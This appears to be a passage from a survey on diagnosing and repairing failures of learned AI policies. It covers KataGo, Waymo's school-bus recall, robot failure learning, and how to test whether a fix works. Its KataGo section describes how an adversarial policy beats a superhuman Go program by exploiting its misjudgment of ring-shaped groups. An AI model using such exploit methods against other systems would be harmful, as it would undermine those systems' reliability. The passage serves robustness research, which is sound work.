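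She can tell these apart by testing her diagnosis on the old policy. If it predicts where that policy fails, including in places she hasn't seen, the diagnosis is probably good and she needs more varied data or another training method. If it doesn't, she has to revisit the diagnosis.

### KataGo and the rings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

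The attacker exploits KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or "visits", before each move, far more than the 64 or so it needs for superhuman play. Wang and colleagues could still beat KataGo at ten million visits, and one of them learned to carry out the attack by hand. Yet the attacker otherwise plays so weakly that it loses to human amateurs.

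KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding rings to its training in December 2022. He started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack. He later added other kinds of ring as online players found them, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. If each game counts equally, the original $\lambda$ was about 0.0008.

The retrained program beat the original attacker every time. But when the researchers resumed the attacker's training against a retrained network from May 2023, the attacker learned a variation that won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

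In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's later networks and two other defences. One defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's practice, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.22, more than 250 times Wu's original figure.

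The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
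|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, after nine rounds | Ring (final attacker) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, after nine rounds | Ring (separately trained attacker) | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Practice with rings could not be expected to fix that. The later ring attacks, which used rings of other sizes or put different stones inside them, are a better test of the retraining. People hardly notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against, but the retrained networks kept losing to new versions.

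The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports that the first ring attack in the table won only 27% of games once KataGo had 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won just 4% at 4,096. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and faced different amounts of search. They also aren't failure rates in normal play, because each attacker had trained specifically to find whatever weakness remained. That is a much harsher test than a few new variants.

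KataGo is a good example of training that generalises poorly despite a sound diagnosis. Wu and the researchers knew that rings were the problem, could explain it to novices in a few sentences, and had many examples. After nine rounds of the arms race, the program won most games against each of the eight earlier attackers, so its loss on the known counterexamples was low, but it still had the fault.

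Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn what makes a ring vulnerable. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. But such a collection is difficult to produce. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

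KataGo has changed since then. In July 2026, its developers announced on the training site the first official support for transformers, and in August they began switching practice games to transformer networks. They describe the new networks as stronger than all earlier ones but don't report results against ring attacks. Nobody else appears to have published win rates against the 2025 or 2026 networks either. The older transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not have removed the fault, but the new networks differ in other ways too, so the old percentages may no longer apply.

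### Repairs by people who aren't experts

The study closest to a test of people repairing a learned policy is *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), which used a clone of Super Mario Bros. An agent trained on the game's original first level failed at three points in a new level. It ran into enemies when there were coins overhead, hit a platform when it tried to jump on an enemy, and jumped in circles forever near an enemy trapped beside a pipe. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning to fix all three failures.

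Each repair worked like this:

1. The user paused the game, went back to the moment when the agent started to go wrong, and asked why it had acted as it did or why it hadn't done something else.
2. The tool answered with a filled-in template. This named the features of the situation that mattered most, the agent's short-term goal, and what would probably have happened after a different action.
3. The user edited the template to say which features should matter, what the agent should do and what goal it should pursue.
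4. The program built a small practice area to match. The agent began with the suggested action, earned reward only for the suggested goal, and stopped practising after reaching it three times.
5. The program copied what the agent had learned into every situation with the features that the user had chosen.

In the last step, the user's hypothesis about the failure directly determines where the repair applies. If a user tells the agent to jump left whenever an enemy is close but forgets to mention the platform overhead, the agent will also jump left when there is no platform. If the user lists too many features, the repair may cover little more than the original failure.

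Twelve of the 13 users got the agent to the end of the level, and the other one couldn't stop it jumping in circles. Fixing the three bugs took about 25 minutes on average. Only eight users made every change they wanted, including changes to the agent's style of play.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi judged the repairs by whether the agent finished the level on which people had been fixing it. They report no results from any other level, including the one on which the agent was trained. The study therefore shows that non-experts can produce repairs that work on the level where they were made, but not whether those repairs removed the faults or broke something elsewhere. The researchers warn that patches with conflicting goals can cause unwanted behaviour in similar situations. They suggest letting users limit a patch to one place, which would prevent some side effects because the fix would apply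 only there.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the bugs by changing the reward. They trained eight new agents this way, which took between three and seven hours each. Two of the agents still had all three bugs. The other six had only the first, running into enemies below coins. The researchers think this bug came from the agent's wrong predictions about what its actions would do, while the other two came from a badly chosen reward. If they are right, a developer who picks the wrong kind of repair can spend hours without fixing the bug. The evidence is thin, though, because they inferred each bug's cause from which repairs had fixed it.

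Prompts are quicker to change, but people can waste a lot of effort on them. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied beginners who wrote prompts asking a language model for short programs, saw which tests the programs failed, and revised the prompts. The researchers changed the vocabulary in prompts to test whether the students lacked technical vocabulary. They also mapped how students edited their prompts after each failure, to test whether students realised how much information the model needed.

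Poor vocabulary was correlated with failure but didn't seem to cause it. The information in the prompt predicted success, and students often got stuck making trivial edits. A failing test shows that the result is wrong but not which fact is missing, so someone whose robot keeps driving into puddles might change "deliver parcels safely" to "deliver parcels very safely" instead of adding that there is a dry route through the west corridor.

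All the students had failing tests, so the study shows how people work with prompts but not whether the failing tests helped or hindered them. The students were also writing prompts for single programs, not repairing an agent that has to act in many situations.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the cars in mid-September changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a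 car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car moved off.

Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. In its account, the company doesn't specify whether the engineers retrained a network or wrote a rule.

NPR (2025) reported in early December that Waymo planned a voluntary recall, and the company filed it on 10 December. Every affected car already had the update that served as the remedy, so the recall changed nothing in the cars.

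Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 violations recorded by the school district in Austin, Texas. The district's lawyer complained that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo offered reassurance about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars didn't get the update until 17 November, so those five cases don't prove that it failed. But the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

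That violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. This would have happened even if the November update had worked perfectly. Someone who saw only the video could not have known that the fault was new.

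In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA writes in *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

This shows that the failures continued after the update, but not that the update was useless. The faulty behaviour had lasted about two months before the update, and about nine months of school followed it. If the number of incidents per month had halved, about 70% of them would still have come after the update. A proper comparison would need to account for how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

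Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). It has also said that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Some incidents may not result in citations, but a long gap would be consistent with later changes having helped.

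Waymo's engineers found the behaviour while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Nothing in these records suggests that one striking example misled them. Their diagnosis may have been right but incomplete.

### Training robots on their failures

Since diagnosis is difficult, a developer might hope to skip it and let a policy learn directly from recordings of its failures. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated robot arms in *LEAF*. They designed 40 tasks with hidden traps, such as a transparent lid on the box where the robot has to put some cubes.

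The researchers trained two robot models, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM, to imitate recorded attempts. One version was trained only on successful attempts. The other was also trained on failures, with each instruction labeled "success" or "failure". At test time, the researchers always gave this second version the "success" label, hoping it had learned the difference. They counted how many of 31 new arrangements of the tasks each model solved within three attempts.

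| Model | Trained on successes only | Trained on successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

Adding failures to the training made the results worse in all three comparisons, and also on the arrangements used in training. The numbers are small, and when only first attempts are counted, one of the three comparisons improved slightly, from two solved to three. Xie and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so each failure replaced a success. They can't tell whether the drop came from training on fewer successes or from something about the failures themselves. Other ways of learning from failures might still work.

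Failures were more useful to language-model agents that could reason about them. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave fresh agents the record of a failed attempt and let them retry the task. Some learned only that the attempt had failed, while others also learned the size of the error, the hidden cause or a repair that worked.

| What the agent learned, besides the record | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
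|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Size of the error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A repair that worked | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Each percentage comes from 14 to 18 failed attempts, which the agents retried in two rounds. Knowing the cause more than doubled the success rate for all three models. For two of the models, a ready-made repair helped slightly less than knowing the cause, apparently because these models followed the repair mechanically when something small went wrong.

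Agents that didn't know the cause of a failure often made trivial changes, as the students did. When the GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they blamed a slip about half the time and adjusted the speed, force or distance. In one retry of the task with the lid, Opus noticed that the arm had stopped too high, decided that the arm had touched the wall of the box, and kept shifting the cubes sideways. An agent that knew about the lid tested the height with an empty gripper, pushed the lid off and finished the task.

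The researchers turned these findings into a short set of written rules. After a failure, the agent must write down what it did and saw, and change at least one important choice, such as where to push or what to move first. It must also test its assumptions with small, reversible movements. With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90% of the tasks within three attempts, up from 75%. But each retry after a reset used the same scene and trap, and the model never changed, so an agent without those notes would have to discover the trap again.

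## Checking a repair: the same situation or a new one

Replaying the original failure is a poor way to check a repair. It shows whether the policy now handles that one case, but people who judge by the replay often approve changes that make the policy worse elsewhere. A better check uses new situations that should trigger the same fault and a sample of situations the old policy handled well.

### Judging an update from one board

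The most direct evidence comes from Solomon and colleagues' experiment with an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. They recruited 308 people online and kept 280, after excluding those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections. Each person went through five rounds:

1. The participant watched the agent play a board, then picked out moves they disagreed with and said what it should have done.
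2. A program chose a new policy from a bank of six that the researchers had trained beforehand. It looked for the one that agreed most often with the participant's corrections so far.
3. The participant saw the old and new policies side by side and kept one of them.

The groups differed only in the third step. One group (62 people) saw both policies on the board they had just corrected. Another (76) saw them on a random board from a set of 18, and a third (73) saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The remaining 69 people saw no comparison and got the new policy automatically. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

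| | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better policy for the corrected board, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Chose the better policy across all 18 boards, when the update did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Average rating for "helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 |

People who saw the same board were the best judges of that board. But when an update made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly less often than chance. They rated the demonstration highly, which is understandable because they had seen exactly what their feedback changed on that board.

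They wrongly assumed that other boards would be similar. The program picked each update to fit people's corrections on particular boards, so an update could easily help on those boards and nowhere else. In the group with automatic updates, the share of updates that helped was nine percentage points higher on the corrected board than overall. At least 9% of updates in that group must therefore have helped on that board without helping overall, and nobody could have spotted those from a replay.

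The choice of new board mattered too. The group shown the board where the two policies differed most judged updates better than the group shown a random board, and ended up with better agents (average score 9.77, compared with 9.02). One likely reason is that two policies often behave alike. If a repaired delivery robot takes the detour only when there is a puddle, and there is a puddle one day in ten, a random day will usually show no change.

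### When the largest difference misleads

The board with the largest difference may be atypical. Suppose the old robot always goes direct and the new one always takes the detour. With the rewards used earlier, the new robot does better by 2.2 on a day with a puddle, and the old one does better by 0.8 on a dry day. The difference is larger with the puddle, so a viewer would see that board and approve the new robot. But the new robot's average return is 2.0, compared with 2.5 for the old one. People in this group misjudged 27% of harmful updates, and some of those updates may have been of this kind.

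A program also needs to know the true reward to find this board. It has to score both policies on every board, and by then it could report which policy has the higher average. Developers with a trustworthy reward and a good set of test situations should look at that average first. They could still use the demonstration to learn how the policy changed, or to notice something the reward leaves out. If they don't trust the reward, they could look for situations where the two policies act differently, but some of those differences won't matter.

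The experiment was also simpler than real debugging. All six policies were fully trained, each for a different set of preferences, whereas retraining can leave a policy with unplanned, half-learned behaviour. The participants weren't developers, and the researchers had made bad moves easy to see. The main statistical tests treat each choice as independent, although each person made several, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small.

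### Trust after an update

An update can make a system more accurate and still leave its users worse off. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paid online workers to sort 150 boxes into defective and sound with advice from an AI system. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for declining it, so they had to learn where the system made mistakes, for instance on blue squares.

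After 75 boxes, an update raised the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better when the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, but when the system got boxes wrong that it used to get right, they did worse than workers whose system never changed, because they had to relearn when to trust it. A developer who checks only the old policy's known weak spots after a repair could similarly miss new ones.

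People's stated trust is a poor guide to whether an update worked. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with help from a model that changed halfway through. Every version of the updated model made the same predictions but with different explanations. People noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that these affected how often they followed the model. In the loan task, however, their stated trust and satisfaction changed according to how well the explanations matched what they already believed. A developer might feel surer of a repair because the policy's new explanation matches her diagnosis.

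### Testing the old policy as well

A pass after a repair is little evidence that the repair worked if the old policy would have passed too. This is a particular problem with language-model agents, which can act differently each time they run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes replaying 536 failed runs three times each, keeping everything before the marked mistake identical. Even so, the failures didn't always recur.

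*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) shows that one success can be misleading. It covered 185 mistakes by language-model agents. When an ordinary agent got a task right on a retry, it solved the same task on the next encounter 52.4% of the time, and on both of the next two 42.9% of the time. For agents that worked out a repair and stored the lesson, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. The lessons helped, but about a third of the repairs that had worked once failed within the next two encounters.

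The remedy is to run the same test with and without the repair. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer did this for five past failures of coding agents, such as a command that wiped uncommitted notes. For each failure, the developer made two copies of the project as it stood just before the fix, then added only the fix to one of them. If the agent no longer fails in the copy without the fix, its success in the other copy isn't evidence that the fix works.

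### Fresh variants, lookalikes and old successes

New variants of a failed task should keep the suspected cause of the failure and change everything else. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates this for language-model agents. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet file but doesn't save the result. The program might build a new task that replaces the spreadsheet with a database query but still requires the agent to save its work. It then runs the same agent on the new task, and a language model judges whether the error recurs. If it does, the diagnosis looks sound, and a developer can use the new task to test a repair.

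A repair also has to leave other behaviour alone. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests lessons that agents write for themselves on four kinds of case. Here is how they would apply to the robot that stops at puddles because it mistakes reflections for holes:

| Kind of case | Example | What a good repair should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | The puddle where it stopped | Keep the robot moving |
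| Fresh variant | Polished tiles, shiny lift doors | Keep the robot moving |
| Lookalike without the fault | A real hole with a wet edge | Still make the robot stop |
| Old success | A carpeted corridor | Still let it deliver the parcel |

A robot that never stops for anything would pass the first two tests but fall into the hole. The agents' lessons often had the same defect. They helped with similar tasks but hurt performance on lookalikes. Broad, vague lessons did much more harm than specific ones, both on lookalikes and on tasks the agents had previously solved. Errors could also build up when the agents kept lessons only because those lessons had improved the original case.

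People debugging a policy can also keep some recorded failures out of the repair and use them as test cases. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) found that agents which learned from their failures could solve some of the tasks they had failed. On held-out tasks, they improved little and sometimes got worse. One model recovered more of its failed tasks than a smaller model did, but its success rate on the held-out tasks fell.

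The value of a held-out test depends on which failures the developer holds out. If all 20 of her recordings show the same puddle, the five she holds out will test almost nothing new. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a stricter approach for robot agents, in which the program that learns from failures is given no failures from certain tasks. Once the developer uses a held-out case to revise the repair, that case is no longer new, so she needs others for the next check.

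For old successes, Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both the old and new versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the robot succeeded in 950 of 1,000 episodes. A repair fixes 40 of the 50 failures but breaks 30 of the successes. The compatibility score is 920/950, or 97%, and a developer who reruns only the failures will see 80% of them fixed. But the overall failure rate falls only from 5% to 4%. Because successes are much more common than failures, breaking a small fraction of them can cancel most of the benefit.

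Real compatibility scores can be far lower. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became more accurate overall. Its compatibility score was 40%, meaning that it now got wrong 60% of the cases it had previously got right.

AI agents that edit software often break working code too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models worked through series of up to 20 requests on the same code. Nearly half of the first failures in these series involved breaking something that had worked before, according to labels assigned by language models. The agents usually broke behaviour they had added themselves for an earlier request.

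### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the repaired robot gets through $n$ fresh variants without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit for $p$, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

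By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% after 30 clean runs and about 1% after 300. If the true rate were higher than the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications from a new operation. It advises using the rule for more than 30 cases, but the exact formula, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, works for any number. *R-BED* (2026) uses the exact formula to show that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean runs bring the limit below 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

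A robot that fails in 5% of ordinary episodes has a 21% chance of getting through 30 of them without a failure, even if nobody has repaired it, so 30 clean runs don't establish that a repair worked. Fresh variants of the original failure are more informative because the old policy fails on them much more often. A calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. If an unrepaired robot fails on 90% of the variants and a repaired one on 10%, a single clean run is nine times as likely with the repaired robot. If a repair reduces failures in ordinary episodes from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean episodes to provide equally strong evidence.

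The developer can do this calculation only if she has measured how often the old policy fails on the variants. The rule of three also applies only to situations like those she tested, so a failure rate below 1% on shiny floors doesn't limit the failure rate on stairs.

Random variation can also make a bad change look good. *SAGE* (2026) compares two ways of deciding whether to accept a change to an agent, a simple rule and a statistical test. On the two benchmarks where the simple rule did worst, it had regression rates of 36.5% and 42.8%, and the test eliminated the regressions. On two others, where the simple rule had rates of 2.5% and 4.8%, the test made little difference.

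### Why near-copies don't count

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Suppose a developer tests the robot on 300 puddles in 12 corridors, 25 to a corridor. If the robot treats all the puddles in a corridor alike, the first result in each corridor determines the other 24. She has effectively done 12 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 22%, not 1%.

Runs are usually related but not identical. Statisticians measure how closely they are related with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 for independent runs and 1 for runs that always have the same result. With $m$ runs in each group, the effective number of runs is roughly

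$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the robot's case, even a correlation of 0.1 makes 300 runs equivalent to about 88 independent ones, which raises the limit to around 3.4%. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for exact work.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how related questions affect the precision of language-model tests. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as wide, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, the margin grew by only 10%. A developer therefore can't tell how much evidence her near-copies provide without checking how similar their results are.

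Repeating the same case shows how consistently the policy handles it, but neither repeats nor near-copies show whether the policy can handle a different case. The same applies to the attempts of a search program that adjusts each one according to the last, like the programs that attacked KataGo. A hundred such attempts make up one search, and Kaur would count them as one trial.

### Regression tests built from past failures

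A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns recorded failures of language-model agents into such tests. In one example, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 of shares, but the agent's trading tool reads this as 1,000 shares and sells about $190,000 worth. Their program replays the language model's recorded request and runs the current version of the tool on it. The test passes if the tool now blocks the sale.

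To find out what such tests miss, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools from six simulated incidents. The tests caught 51 of the changes. No test built from the same recordings could have caught another 110, because those changes made no difference on the recorded input. For example, changing a limit from "more than" to "at least" has no effect on an order far above the limit. The remaining 31 altered only details that the tests were designed to ignore.

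None of the changes that these tests missed would have allowed the recorded action again. The tests are good at stopping an exact repeat, but passing them is weak evidence that the whole fault is gone, as with plausible patches in conventional software. They also reuse the language model's first response from the recording, so they can't show whether retraining the model or editing its prompt would lead it to make a different request.

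Related failures seem to be common. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks in which a language-model agent could add a lesson after each failure. The agent failed 142 times, and 81% of those failures resembled at least one later failure. A program identified the similar failures from descriptions, so some of them may have had different causes.

One failed case may be due to chance, and an average over every test can hide a serious decline in one area. *CASPER* (2026) therefore favours tracking slices, or groups of similar cases, an idea it credits to work by Ma and colleagues on detecting toxic language. For the robot, this would mean replacing the puddle recording with several dozen runs across different shiny floors and comparing their failure rate before and after each update.
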